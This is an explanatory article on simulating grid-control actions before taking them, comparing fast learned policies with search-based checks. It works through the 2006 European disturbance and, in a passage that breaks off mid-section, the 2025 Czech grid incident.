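# Testing actions in a simulator before taking them: safety checks and fast learned policies in control

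## Testing an action in a simulator before taking it: the basic ideas

Control means observing a system, such as an electricity grid or a robot arm, and choosing actions that keep it in a desired condition. The controller can be a person, a program or both together. Some controllers calculate the effect of an action before taking it, using a simulator, a program that computes what state the system would reach if the controller took a given action now. Others use a policy, a rule that maps the observed state directly to an action. The policy is usually a neural network trained in advance, so it needs little computation at inference time, when it chooses an action.

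Suppose a line in a transmission grid is carrying 5% more current than its limit. A trained policy receives the measurements and, about a millisecond later, orders a switching operation at a nearby substation. A more cautious controller first simulates the same operation as a candidate action, meaning one that is under consideration but has not yet been carried out. If the simulator shows that the switching would relieve the overloaded line but load its neighbour to 120% of its limit, the cautious controller rejects the operation and tries another, whereas the policy has already ordered it. In many other cases the proposed operation would have been fine, and simulating it only adds delay while the line continues to heat. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which simulating more candidates improves safety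 and robustness but increases runtime.

### Lines, limits and cascades

A transmission grid carries power from generators towards the places that use it, at roughly 100,000 to 765,000 volts. Its lines meet at substations, where generators and loads also connect (a load is the combined demand of, say, a town). As van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) explain in their survey of learned grid control, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, operators have to match generation to demand, hold voltages in a safe range and keep every line within its thermal limit. Power spreads over all the available paths in proportions set by physics, so nobody can direct it from a particular generator to a particular customer, and the effect of a change somewhere in the network is hard to guess.

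Line loading, written ρ, is the current on a line divided by its thermal limit, so 1.0 (or 100%) is the limit. Above that, the conductor overheats and sags towards the ground, and automatic protection or an operator will normally disconnect the line to prevent damage. European rules let operators define overloads that a line may carry for a limited time, so a line above 1.0 can often stay connected for a while.

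Disconnecting a line protects it but shifts its current to other lines. For example, three identical parallel lines, each with a limit of 1,000 amperes, might together carry 2,400 amperes. Each is within its limit, at a loading of 0.8. If one trips (disconnects automatically), the other two carry 1,200 amperes each, a loading of 1.2. If another trips before anyone intervenes, the last line carries all 2,400 amperes and will soon go out of service too. Real grids are meshes, where the current is shared less evenly, but this is the mechanism of a cascade, which can black out part or all of a grid.

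The N-1 criterion requires that the loss of any single element not endanger the rest of the grid. The three lines in the example violate it even while all three are in service and comfortably under their limits. To satisfy it, they could carry no more than 2,000 amperes together, a loading of about 0.67 each. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), which governs the operation of transmission systems in the EU, uses this idea to classify the state of a grid. A grid is in the normal state if it is within its limits now and would remain so after any outage on an agreed contingency list, counting the corrective steps available to the operator. It is in the alert state if it is within its limits now but some listed outage would push it outside them despite those steps, and in the emergency state if something is already over its limit. The three lines are therefore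 in the normal state if the operator has a remedy ready that could bring the remaining two back under 1.0 in time after an outage, and in the alert state otherwise.

Operators cannot establish this by reading meters, because the outages in question have not happened. The regulation defines contingency analysis as a computer-based simulation of the outages on the list, and the European Commission requires operators to run it at least once every 15 minutes. In North America, the standard TOP-001-3 of the reliability body NERC requires a "Real-time Assessment" at least every 30 minutes. ReliabilityFirst's *Documenting Real time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020) emphasises that this assessment is a human judgement about the output of programs. Grid operators must therefore already simulate what might go wrong. Simulating their own planned actions uses the same calculation with a different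 change to the grid.

### Redispatch and topology actions

A remedial action is a step that brings a grid back within its limits or keeps it there. Redispatch, one such action, relieves an overloaded line by lowering the output of a generator on the sending side and raising the output of one on the receiving side. This costs money because it moves production away from the cheapest plants.

A topology action changes how the lines are connected. The simplest kind takes a line out of service or puts it back. The other kind changes the connections inside a substation, where lines, generators and loads attach to heavy conductors called busbars. The grids in most research on learned control have two busbars per substation. If everything is on one busbar, or a switch joins the two, the substation behaves as a single node. Moving some of the elements to the other busbar and separating the two turns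 the substation into two nodes, and current that used to pass straight through has to take another route. No generator changes its output, and the action costs almost nothing.

American grid operators have begun to use this to save money as well as for safety. On 19 August 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved a plan by the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in all or part of 17 states. Howland (2026), in *FERC approves SPP ‘topology optimization’ plan for cutting grid congestion*, reports that a similar approach had saved the market of SPP's neighbour MISO nearly $100 million that year. MISO began using the approach in 2023, according to a concurring statement in FERC's *Docket No. ER26-2592-000*.

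One problem with topology actions is their number. A substation with N elements allows up to 2^N assignments to two busbars, as *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. Ten elements allow 1,024 assignments, or 512 if those that differ only by swapping the two busbars are counted once. Some of these are invalid because they would cut off a load or a generator, but many remain. One test grid with 36 substations has around 65,000 possible actions. Intuition is also an unreliable guide to which actions will help. Joining two busbars can raise the current on the line the operator wants to relieve, as it did in northern Germany on 4 November 2006.

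### What the simulator does

To simulate an action, a control-room system first needs the grid's present state. Measurements are incomplete and slightly inconsistent, so a program called a state estimator fits a consistent set of voltages and flows to them. The simulator copies this estimate and applies the candidate action to the copy, leaving the real grid unchanged. It then calculates the resulting flows and compares them with the limits.

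The solving step is the power flow calculation, also called a load flow calculation. At every node i, the power that enters from generators and leaves to loads must equal the power that flows out along the lines:

$$P_i = \sum_j V_i V_j \left( G_{ij} \cos\theta_{ij} + B_{ij} \sin\theta_{ij} \right)$$

Here V is the voltage at a node, θ_ij is the difference in phase angle between nodes i and j (how far one alternating voltage runs ahead of the other), and G and B describe the electrical properties of the connection between them. A second equation of the same form covers reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work but affects voltage. Generation and demand are mostly known, but many of the voltages and all but one of the angles are unknown. A topology action changes G and B because it changes which nodes are connected.

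The equations are nonlinear, so the simulator solves them by repeated correction. It guesses the unknown voltages and angles, calculates how far each node is from balance, solves a linear system for a correction, and repeats until the imbalance is negligible. *Low-rank corrections to a shared reference Jacobian* (Hunkemöller, Westerbeck and colleagues, 2026) found that four rounds were enough for the large majority of single outages on a test grid with 2,869 buses (nodes), provided the calculation started from the solved state of the intact grid. The simulator then computes the current on each line from the final voltages and divides it by the line's thermal limit to get the loading.

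The DC approximation reduces computation by replacing the equations with linear ones. *Accelerated DC loadflow solver for topology optimization* (Westerbeck, van Dijk and colleagues, 2025) uses it to evaluate large batches of small grid changes without solving the whole system afresh each time. *Voltage-sensitive distribution factors for contingency analysis and topology optimization* (Titz, Witthaut and colleagues, 2025) uses a related linear method on graphics processors to compute more than a million power flows per second on networks of several thousand buses. The basic DC version ignores reactive power and voltage limits, and Hunkemöller and colleagues warn that linear approximations can fail when a grid is under stress. That is when an operator most wants to know whether an action is safe. It is therefore sensible to screen many candidate actions with the linear method and then run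 the full calculation on the few that pass.

### How far ahead to look

The shallowest form of simulation checks one step ahead. The controller applies the action in the simulator, solves one power flow and checks whether any line's loading exceeds 1.0. It can do this for a single proposed action or for every candidate. A greedy expert simulates every candidate and takes the one that gives the lowest maximum line loading.

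An action can pass this check and still leave the grid one fault away from a cascade, as with the three lines at 0.8. A stricter check repeats the power flow for each candidate with one line removed, then with another removed, and so on. de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2024), in *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions*, built a rule-based agent of this type. It scores each action by the worst loading over the outages it tries,

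$$\rho^{N-1}(a) = \max_{l}\; \rho^{\max}(a, l),$$

where ρ^max(a, l) is the highest line loading after action a and the loss of line l. Among actions that keep every line below 1.0 with no outage, the agent takes the one with the lowest score. If no action qualifies, or if every qualifying action leaves some outage that would bring the grid down, it goes back to being greedy.

A multi-step search also evaluates later steps, because some overloads need two or three switching operations in sequence and the first may look useless by itself. In the documentation for the Grid2Op research software, *Model Based / Planning methods* shows how to chain simulations so that each starts from the predicted result of the one before. The controller then carries out only the first action of the best sequence and can plan again at the next step. The search also needs forecasts of demand and generation, and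 it is of little use if they are poor. With 200 candidate actions at each of three steps, there are eight million sequences, which would take one processor about 22 hours at 10 milliseconds per power flow. Tree-search methods make this manageable by exploring only the promising branches.

### Where a policy gets its answers

Training a policy by imitation starts with an expert whose decisions are good but slow. De Jong and colleagues had their greedy and N-1 agents run a simulated 14-bus grid and recorded the agents' actions, producing 196,477 state-action pairs for training. The network's inputs were measurements of power, voltage, current and line loading, along with the busbar to which each element was attached. For each element, the network output a number between 0 and 1 indicating whether to move that element to the other busbar. Training adjusted the network's weights to bring these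 outputs closer to the expert's choices. Since some outputs did not correspond to any permitted action, a final step replaced them with the nearest valid action.

In reinforcement learning there is no expert to copy. The policy acts in a simulated grid and receives a reward after each step, for example a higher one when the lines are less heavily loaded. Training changes the weights so as to increase the expected sum

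$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

in which r is the reward for taking action a in state s at time t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. This gives the policy a reason to accept a slightly worse loading now if it avoids a blackout this afternoon, and it can find behaviour that no available expert shows. Learning by trial and error is also less efficient than copying, and it leaves more uncertainty about what the network will do.

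Both methods run a great deal of simulation beforehand, when nobody is waiting for a decision. At inference time the trained network performs a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions, without going through candidate actions or repeatedly solving equations. De Jong and colleagues measured 0.57 milliseconds per decision. This is no faster than a single calculation by a good power flow solver. The optimised solver in lightsim2grid's *Benchmarks (solvers)* takes about 0.07 milliseconds per calculation on a 14-bus grid, although the comparison is rough because the machine and surrounding software were different. A policy saves time mainly because one pass through the network replaces hundreds or thousands of power flow calculations.

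A controller that relies on a learned policy alone does not calculate the consequences of its actions. The network will output an action for any state, including states unlike anything in its training data, and the output may not show that the action would overload a line. An obvious compromise is to let the policy learn most of the search but still simulate a little at inference time, before acting. This remaining simulation is a residual simulation check. The literature has no settled name for it, though de Jong and colleagues call some of their combinations of policy and simulation hybrid agents. The check may cover only the policy's top-ranked action or its top few, with or without outages.

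### What the check costs

A simple formula gives the mean time per decision:

$$\text{mean decision time} = t_{\text{policy}} + q \times k \times (1 + m) \times t_{\text{sim}}$$

The policy takes time t_policy at every step. The controller runs simulations at a share q of the steps, typically those at which some line is close to its limit (de Jong and colleagues set the threshold at a loading of 0.97). At each of these steps, it simulates k candidate actions, each once with no outage and once for each of m outages. Each power-flow calculation takes time t_sim. The formula assumes that these calculations run one after another and all take equally long.

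Let t_policy be 1 millisecond and t_sim 10 milliseconds. This t_sim is realistic for Grid2Op's default solver, which took 8.8 milliseconds per power flow on a 14-bus grid and 10.5 on a 118-bus grid in lightsim2grid's August 2026 timings. With 200 candidates, 20 outages for each and simulation at 5% of steps, a triggered decision requires 200 × 21 = 4,200 power flows and takes about 42 seconds. Averaged over all steps, the time is about 2.1 seconds per step. Checking one action once takes 10 milliseconds.

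| What the controller simulates when triggered | k | m | Triggered decision | Mean over all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (policy alone) | 0 | 0 | 1 ms | 1 ms |
| The policy's action | 1 | 0 | 11 ms | 1.5 ms |
| The policy's action, with outages | 1 | 20 | 211 ms | 11.5 ms |
| All candidates | 200 | 0 | 2.0 s | 0.10 s |
| All candidates, with outages | 200 | 20 | 42 s | 2.1 s |

The mean of 2.1 seconds in the bottom row is misleading, because 95% of decisions take a millisecond and the other 5% take 42 seconds. If the controller had to answer within ten seconds, the mean would be well under the limit, yet the controller would miss the deadline every time it had to simulate. The slow decisions are also unlikely to be spread evenly over the day. They come when lines are near their limits, often several in a row, which is when delay does the most harm. A comparison of controllers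 should therefore include the peak time as well as the mean.

Better software changes all of these figures. The optimised solver takes about 0.16 milliseconds for a power flow on the 118-bus grid, so 4,200 of them take 0.7 seconds. In practice, the surrounding program then takes most of the time. A complete Grid2Op step with that solver takes nearly 0.5 milliseconds, so about 2 seconds is a more realistic estimate for the whole search. A controller can also divide the candidates among many processors, since they do not depend on each other.

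Checks take longer on larger grids, because each power flow takes longer and there are more outages to try. According to lightsim2grid's *Benchmarks (grid size)*, the time per outage rises from 0.01 milliseconds at 14 buses to more than 9 milliseconds at 9,241 buses. For the 2,869-bus grid, Hunkemöller and colleagues list 3,804 single outages, at 2.35 milliseconds each on one processor core and 0.126 milliseconds on 80 cores. A full N-1 check of one action therefore takes about 9 seconds on one core or half a second on 80, and checking 200 candidates takes about half an hour or a minute and a half, respectively. Their solver, on one graphics processor, takes between 0.155 and 0.342 milliseconds per outage, but the faster variant fails to converge in about a tenth of cases. At this scale, an exhaustive search on ordinary hardware can take longer than the 15 minutes between two compulsory contingency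 analyses, while a full check of the policy's single proposal still fits within that time.

A residual check keeps the peak decision time low only if the controller can respond quickly to a failed check. Simulating one action can show that the action is bad, but it does not identify a better one. The controller can do nothing and wait for the next step, which takes no more time but leaves the overload in place. It can instead fall back on the full search. The mean decision time then stays low as long as the policy is usually right, but the slowest decision takes as long as it would have without a policy.

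## Why grid operators re-simulate an action: Germany, 4 November 2006

On the evening of 4 November 2006, E.ON Netz, then one of Germany's four transmission operators, took a line out of service so that a ship could pass, and half an hour later joined two busbars to relieve another line. It had not fully calculated the effect of either step. Joining the busbars increased the current on the line it was meant to relieve, and within seconds the grid of continental Europe split into three parts. UCTE, the association that then coordinated the continent's transmission operators, published the fullest account, *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*, in January 2007.

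### An analysis for the wrong hour

The line, a double-circuit 380-kilovolt connection between Conneforde and Diele, crosses the river Ems downstream of the Meyer shipyard. Large cruise ships cannot pass safely beneath it while it is live. E.ON Netz had switched it off for ships 14 times since 1995, according to *Systemstörung im deutschen und europäischen Verbundsystem am 4. November 2006* (2007), the report of the investigation by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. On 18 September the shipyard asked for another disconnection, at 1 a.m. on 5 November, for the Norwegian Pearl.

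E.ON Netz analysed the outage with standard planning data, found no violation of the N-1 criterion and gave provisional approval on 27 October. It also told two neighbouring operators, RWE in Germany and TenneT in the Netherlands, about the outage. Both ran N-1 calculations and found their grids would be heavily loaded but secure. E.ON Netz and TenneT agreed to cut the trading capacity across their border by 350 MW during the outage, and TenneT later cut the capacity from RWE by another 159 MW.

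At about noon on 3 November, the shipyard asked to bring the disconnection forward by three hours, to 10 p.m. on 4 November, and E.ON Netz agreed. UCTE's account is inconsistent about how E.ON Netz checked the new time. One passage mentions a new analysis that found no N-1 violation, while another describes only an "empirical" evaluation, meaning a judgement from experience. Bundesnetzagentur found that E.ON Netz had not run an N-1 calculation or any other simulation. The planners thought the change would make the outage easier because they expected more demand and less wind power at the earlier hour, and therefore less power flowing from east to west.

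This was a reasonable guess, but nobody tested it. The request had also come too late to reduce cross-border trade for that evening, because the auction rules fixed the capacity at about 8 a.m. the day before. The forecast that E.ON Netz sent to other operators on 3 November still showed the line in service, and RWE and TenneT did not learn of the new time until about 7 p.m. on 4 November. The only thorough analysis therefore covered a different hour and included trade reductions that no longer applied.

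### From the outage to the split

At 21:29, E.ON Netz ran a load flow calculation on live data, with Conneforde–Diele modelled as out of service. No line exceeded its limit. The staff judged from experience, without simulating further outages, that the N-1 criterion would hold. RWE and TenneT confirmed that their own grids would be secure, and E.ON Netz switched off the two circuits at 21:38 and 21:39.

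The power moved to lines further south. One of these, from E.ON Netz's substation at Landesbergen to RWE's at Wehrendorf, picked up more than 600 MW and was carrying about 1,780 amperes by 21:41. Two other lines, Elsen–Twistetal and Elsen–Bechterdissen, also triggered warnings. E.ON Netz's internal rules allowed a temporary overload of 25%, so the dispatchers saw no immediate need to act. At 21:41, RWE told them by telephone that its own warning value for the Wehrendorf line was about 1,800 amperes.

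The flow on the Wehrendorf line began to rise again shortly after 22:00. By 22:07 it had passed RWE's warning value and reached about 1,900 amperes, and at 22:08 RWE called to ask for urgent action. The E.ON Netz dispatchers decided to join the two busbars at Landesbergen. Operators normally kept these apart when a particular power plant was running, to limit short-circuit currents, but the plant was off that evening. The dispatchers expected the change to reduce the current on the line by about 80 amperes. They did not run a load flow calculation, and in the rush did not consult RWE again.

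They joined the busbars at 22:10:11. Two seconds later, the protection equipment at Wehrendorf disconnected the line, at a current of 2,120 amperes. When UCTE's investigators later simulated the action, it raised the flow on the line from 1,225 to 1,274 MW and the current by 67 amperes.

A 220-kilovolt line failed two seconds after the first, another 380-kilovolt line failed four seconds after that, and the cascade then spread south through Germany and Austria into Croatia and Hungary. By 22:10:28, 15 seconds after the first line tripped, the western part of the grid had separated from the north-east, and the south-east separated at almost the same moment. The west, from Portugal to part of Germany, lost 8,940 MW of imports, about 5% of what it was generating. Its frequency fell from 50 to about 49 hertz in eight seconds. Many wind farms and small power plants disconnect automatically when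 the frequency drops that far, so the west lost another 10,900 MW of generation. To stop the fall, operators and automatic relays cut off about 17,000 MW of consumption and 1,600 MW of pumps at storage plants.

More than 15 million households lost power. Operators cut from 3% of demand in the Netherlands, next to the fault, to 19% in Portugal. The north-east had too much generation, and its frequency peaked at about 51.4 hertz. The south-east was short of only about 800 MW and had little trouble. Operators reconnected the three parts after 38 minutes, and conditions were back to normal everywhere in under two hours.

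### Why joining two busbars can raise the current

E.ON Netz explained its choice with the rule of thumb that connecting a grid more tightly usually makes the flows more even. The European energy regulators quote this rule in ERGEG's *The lessons to be learned from the large disturbance* (2007). A small example shows why the rule can fail.

Suppose a source sends 600 MW to a town over two separate paths, one through busbar A and the other through busbar B. Each path consists of two lines, one into the busbar and one out of it. The division of power depends on the lines' reactances, a measure of how strongly each one opposes alternating current. In the DC approximation, the flow f on a line is the difference in phase angle between its ends divided by its reactance x:

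$$f = \frac{\theta_{\text{from}} - \theta_{\text{to}}}{x}$$

The path through A has a reactance of 2 on the way in and 1 on the way out. The path through B has 1 on the way in and 2 on the way out. Each path has a total reactance of 3, so each carries 300 MW.

Now the operator joins A and B, hoping to relieve the line that leaves A. The two busbars become a single node, and the power divides once on the way in and again on the way out. On the way in, the line to A has twice the reactance of the line to B, so it carries 200 MW and the other carries 400 MW. On the way out, the line leaving A has half the reactance of the line leaving B, so it carries 400 MW. The extra 200 MW crosses from B to A through the switch that joins them. If the line leaving A has a limit of 350 MW, its loading rises from 0.86 to 1.14.

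If the two reactances within each path are swapped, each path still carries 300 MW before the switching, but the line leaving A carries only 200 MW after it, a loading of 0.57. An operator who looked only at the line flows before the switching would see the same numbers in both grids.

| Reactances through A (in, out) | Reactances through B (in, out) | Flow leaving A, busbars separate | Flow leaving A, busbars joined |
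|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 300 MW | 400 MW |
| 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 300 MW | 200 MW |
| 1, 1 | 3, 1 | 400 MW | 300 MW |

In the bottom row, the rule of thumb works for the outgoing lines, which carry 400 and 200 MW while the busbars are separate and 300 MW each once the operator joins them. But the load on the line into A rises from 400 to 450 MW.

What decides the outcome is the difference in phase angle between the two busbars before the switching. In the top row, the angle falls by 2 × 300 = 600 units between the source and A, but by only 300 units between the source and B. B is ahead, so power flows from B to A as soon as the two connect. For this small grid, joining the busbars raises the flow on the line leaving A whenever

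$$\frac{x_{B,\text{out}}}{x_{A,\text{out}}} > \frac{x_{B,\text{in}}}{x_{A,\text{in}}}$$

A real substation has no such simple test. Landesbergen was connected to Dollern, Ovenstädt and Grohnde as well as Wehrendorf, and each connection led into a mesh of other lines that also affected the angles. A power flow calculation accounts for all these lines, which is hard for an operator to do mentally during an alarm.

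### Was there time to calculate?

The dispatchers joined the busbars about three minutes after the current passed RWE's warning value at 22:07. They probably had time to run one load flow calculation first, since the same control room had run one on live data at 21:29. That would be easy today, when even a full N-1 check of one action can take only seconds, according to timings by Hunkemöller and colleagues.

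Whether the simulation would have stopped the dispatchers depends on what they compared its result with. Adding the simulated increase of 67 amperes to the 1,900 amperes on the line at 22:07 gives about 1,970 amperes. The line would trip at 2,100, so a test that checked only for tripping might have allowed the action. The actual current was 2,120 amperes, probably because the flow was still rising and the switching set off oscillations. A calculation would still have shown clearly that the action raised the current, so the useful comparison was with doing nothing. A greedy expert makes that comparison automatically if "do nothing" is among its candidate actions.

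Even the expected fall of 80 amperes would have left the line at about 1,820 amperes, above RWE's warning value of 1,795. If a calculation had ruled out the busbar action at 22:08, E.ON Netz would have had few alternatives. Redispatch would have relieved the line, but E.ON Netz needed at least 15 minutes to activate it.

UCTE's *Interim Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* listed the busbar decision and the line outage as part of the triggering sequence that E.ON Netz failed to check by simulation. UCTE's investigators finally concluded that the busbar decision "cannot be considered as a cause" of the disturbance, because the grid was already insecure. That is fair as a judgement of the grid's state, since any similar disturbance could have tripped the line. But the busbar action tripped it at that moment, and a calculation could have shown that the action would make matters worse.

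E.ON Netz had much more time earlier. UCTE simulated the grid as it stood just after the outage and found that losing either Elsen–Twistetal or Elsen–Bechterdissen, the two lines that had triggered warnings at 21:39, would have pushed the Wehrendorf line above 2,100 amperes and tripped it at once. E.ON Netz's N-1 tool was slow to use because staff had to start it by hand and enter one outage at a time, whereas other German operators generally ran the whole calculation automatically every 15 minutes. But simulating just one of these two outages at 21:29 would have given E.ON Netz a reason to leave the line in service and make the ship wait.

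At 21:41 the dispatchers still had time for redispatch. They knew of suitable plants, including Wilhelmshaven and Heyden, and E.ON Netz had used them in similar situations. German law required operators to try measures without direct cost first, such as topology actions, and to pay for redispatch only if those were not enough. This order makes economic sense, but it meant that a dispatcher in a hurry started with the actions whose effects are hardest to guess.

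ERGEG suggests that E.ON Netz could even have reconnected the line over the Ems, but this would probably have been difficult. Bundesnetzagentur records that E.ON Netz confirmed to the shipyard at 21:42 that the line was dead, so it would first have had to make sure the ship was clear. The phase angle between the two ends of the line had also jumped from 5 to 34 degrees, and connecting across such a large difference sends a surge of power through the line.

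### Whose limit counts

An earlier calculation would have helped only if it used the right limit. The two operators protected their ends of the Landesbergen–Wehrendorf line with different settings:

| Current on the line | E.ON Netz, at Landesbergen | RWE, at Wehrendorf |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous thermal limit | 2,000 A | 2,000 A |
| Main warning value | 2,000 A | 1,795 A |
| Highest accepted value | 2,550 A, for up to an hour | 1,995 A |
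| Automatic disconnection | 3,000 A | 2,100 A |

A line goes out of service when either end disconnects it, so the lower limit, 2,100 amperes, applied. The E.ON Netz dispatchers did not take it into account. RWE said it had supplied its settings in writing in September 2003, and it mentioned them again by phone that evening. The Bundesnetzagentur could not explain why E.ON Netz did not use information it already had until it was too late.

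An N-1 calculation that used E.ON Netz's own settings could have misled the dispatchers. It would have shown the line carrying more than 2,000 amperes after the loss of one of the Elsen lines. E.ON Netz's rules allowed this for a while if the current stayed below 2,550 amperes, so the dispatchers might have concluded that they would have time to respond. With RWE's setting, the line would disconnect immediately at the same current, and its load would shift to other lines.

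RWE had the right limit and did run the calculations. Its automatic N-1 analysis ran at 21:20, 21:35, 21:50 and 22:05 with the outage over the Ems included, and each time it showed RWE's grid to be secure. That result was correct for RWE's own grid, which could withstand the loss of the Wehrendorf line, but the analysis did not include outages inside E.ON Netz's grid. No UCTE rule specified how far into a neighbour's territory the analysis had to extend. Faulty inputs or software can also make a simulation wrong, as the Czech incident of 2025 and the North American blackout of 2003 show.

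### Why an old result is not enough

The October N-1 analysis would have needed repeating even if the ship had kept to its schedule, because it used planning data from before anyone could know the wind, demand and trade on the night. Bundesnetzagentur notes that E.ON Netz's approval was therefore provisional and depended on checking the grid again immediately before the switching.

Even a live result can go out of date within minutes. Between 22:02 and 22:10, the flow on the Wehrendorf line rose by about 130 MW. UCTE attributes about 70 MW of this to a shift in the exchange between Germany and the Netherlands, and about 30 MW to three power plants increasing their output. Generators and traders commonly change their schedules on the hour, and UCTE describes the rise as normal for that time of the evening. ERGEG found no support in the data for E.ON Netz's claim that it was sudden and unforeseeable.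 A forecast would not have predicted the exact change, but the operator could have allowed for one of this size.

The grid's layout had also changed. The substation at Borken normally ran as one node, but construction work had split it into two, which blocked east-to-west power flow through that part of the grid. The loss of the Conneforde–Diele line then changed how power divided over the remaining lines, so a given increase in exports to the Netherlands put more load on the line to Wehrendorf. Such changes make both old calculations and a dispatcher's experience less reliable. A dispatcher may have seen a switching action work several times, but always with a different set of lines in service.

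These are good reasons to simulate an action again just before taking it, even after a careful study the week before. The new simulation should start from the measured state and the actual wiring, include the limits at both ends of lines shared with neighbours, and compare the result with that of leaving the grid alone. If conditions are changing quickly, it should also allow a margin for possible changes in the next few minutes.

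E.ON Netz blamed the disturbance largely on human error. The regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, considered that too one-sided, because the control room's equipment left staff to decide whether to run an N-1 calculation. An automatic calculation shows them the result even if they don't think to ask for it. The regulator accepted the operators' argument that nobody can write rules for every critical situation and that experience remains essential. It also pointed out that a calculation is worthless if staff ignore or misread the result.

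### What the rules now require

UCTE's first recommendation after the disturbance was to make regular online N-1 simulations mandatory, include outages outside an operator's own area in them, and check the effect of remedial actions numerically. Bundesnetzagentur called for automatic N-1 calculations at least every 15 minutes, and extra ones in situations that each operator should define in advance. ERGEG interpreted the existing requirement to monitor the N-1 criterion "at any time" as a duty to run the analysis regularly and whenever an operator plans or makes a topology change.

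That requirement came from UCTE's operation handbook, which the operators had made binding on each other by contract but which, as ERGEG complained, did not have the force of law. In the EU, the guideline on transmission system operation that the European Commission adopted in 2017 now does. It is still in force, and the current consolidated version dates from March 2021. Besides the analysis every 15 minutes, it contains several provisions that bear directly on the mistakes of 2006:

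- Operators must simulate outages across an "observability area", which includes the parts of neighbouring grids that affect their own.
- Neighbouring operators must agree on common security limits for the lines between them, and on the settings of the protection equipment.
- An operator preparing a remedial action that affects others must assess its impact together with them, both inside and outside its own area.
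- In choosing a remedial action, it must consider the risk that the action itself will fail or cause harm, including the risk of faults from topology changes.

The rules may change again. ACER, the EU's agency for cooperation between energy regulators, has recommended amendments to the regulation, and its *Annex 3* (2025) contains the full amended text.

In North America, NERC requires grid operators to perform a Real-time Assessment every half hour, using real-time data to evaluate the grid as it is and as it would be after possible outages. The inputs must include lines and generators that are out of service, equipment ratings and the known status of protection systems. If the assessment shows that the grid is exceeding an operating limit, the operator must start carrying out its plan to bring the grid back within that limit.

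A regular analysis on either schedule could have revealed the danger in 2006 if it had used the right limits and outages. Thirty-one minutes passed between the disconnection of the second circuit over the Ems and the loss of the Wehrendorf line, long enough for at least two European analyses or one North American one. But only two seconds passed between joining the busbars at Landesbergen and losing the line. No periodic calculation runs often enough to catch that kind of mistake, so the operator has to simulate the action before carrying it out.

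## When the simulation is wrong or missing: Czech Republic 2025 and North America 2003

ČEPS, the Czech transmission operator, had far better tools in 2025 than E.ON Netz did in 2006. Its control system automatically simulated every listed outage once a minute. On 4 July 2025 the grid passed this test 25 seconds before a line failed, and within nine minutes about 28% of the country's demand had lost power. The fullest record of the calculations is the ICS Investigation Expert Panel's *Grid Incident in Czech Republic on 4 July 2025* (2025), a factual report by European grid operators and regulators. In North America in 2003, a regional coordinator had no working simulation for most of the afternoon before a blackout that affected about 50 million people.

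### What the Czech calculations covered

Ten 400-kilovolt lines and one 220-kilovolt line were out of service that day for modernisation, and two more 400-kilovolt lines for maintenance and repairs. During the morning, simulation worked as intended. At 11:01 the N-1 analysis showed that an outage elsewhere would overload line V201. The dispatchers considered several ways of regrouping the lines on the busbars at the Čechy Střed substation and chose one that differed from the previous day's plan. The new arrangement was in place by 11:12, and a minute later the analysis showed that the grid was secure.

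The largest flow into the area that later lost power was on V411, a 400-kilovolt line carrying about 1,200 MW, or 77% of its capacity. V208, a 220-kilovolt line into the same area, carried 17 MW. In the last analysis before the fault, losing V411 would have loaded V208 to 98.2% of that day's 724-ampere limit, or about 711 amperes. A transformer at Hradec would have reached 110.6%, but it could carry 120% for three hours, so the grid met the N-1 criterion.

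Line V411 tripped at 11:51:08 after a conductor broke at a badly repaired joint and fell. By 11:52, line V208 was loaded to 126.1%, and its loading later reached 142.9%. The simulation had covered the effect of this outage on V208, but within a minute the actual current was about 200 amperes higher than predicted.

The error came from the power plants. The loss of V411 disturbed the surrounding grid, and several nearby generators measured a frequency more than 0.2 hertz away from 50. They then switched automatically to a control mode that adjusts each unit's output according to its own speed and is meant for a grid that has broken into islands. But the area was still connected to the rest of Europe, where the frequency had hardly moved. Unit 6 of the Ledvice power plant lost 110 MW almost at once. A stuck valve then shut down its boiler, and by 11:52:45 the unit had lost its remaining 182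 MW. Smaller plants in the distribution grid also disconnected or reduced their output. ČEPS estimated the total loss by 11:52 at 340 to 440 MW, which now had to come in over the remaining lines.

ČEPS ran three kinds of calculation, and none of them included this sequence:

| Calculation | How often | Last result before the fault | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-1 analysis | Every minute | V208 at 98.2% after the loss of V411 | Plants losing output because of the outage |
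| Cascade simulation | Every 15 minutes | No cascade | The same, and anything that happened between runs |
| Dynamic stability | Every minute | Every generator above the 100-millisecond threshold | Changes of control mode, boiler failures |

The N-1 analysis compares two steady states, one with the line and one without it. It doesn't simulate the seconds in between, so it misses how the outage itself will change what the generators do. *Ověření odpovědí ČEPS na dotazy ERÚ (otázky 1–16)* (2026), an independent review for the Czech regulator by the electrical engineering faculty of the Czech Technical University in Prague (ČVUT FEL), confirmed that the classic N-1 criterion leaves out dynamic stability.

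ČEPS did have a dynamic calculation, which worked out how long a short circuit near each large generator could last before the generator fell out of step with the grid. The lowest result at 11:50 was 129 milliseconds, at the Dalešice pumped-storage plant, and the result for Ledvice unit 6 was 251 milliseconds. These results gave no warning because Ledvice unit 6 stayed in step with the grid even as it stopped producing power.

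The cascade simulation goes further than the N-1 analysis. If an outage pushes a line above 110%, a transformer above 125% or a busbar coupler (the switch that joins two busbars) above its tripping current, the program removes that element too and recalculates. V208 stayed below 100% in the model, so the program did not remove it. The program runs at 5, 20, 35 and 50 minutes past each hour, and the incident began about a minute after one run and ended five minutes before the next. A run at 11:53 that started from the real state of the grid would probably have removed V208 and shown what happened next.

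### Switching off V208

After V411 was lost, three heavily loaded connections still supplied the area: V208, and a busbar coupler and a transformer at the Krasíkov substation. The dispatchers were unsure of the cause, because the circuit breaker of Ledvice unit 6 stayed closed even after the unit had stopped producing power, and some smaller plants send ČEPS no live data. The current on V208 had also passed 900 amperes, the top of its meters' range, so the control system could only estimate it. The first four contingency analyses after the fault did not converge.

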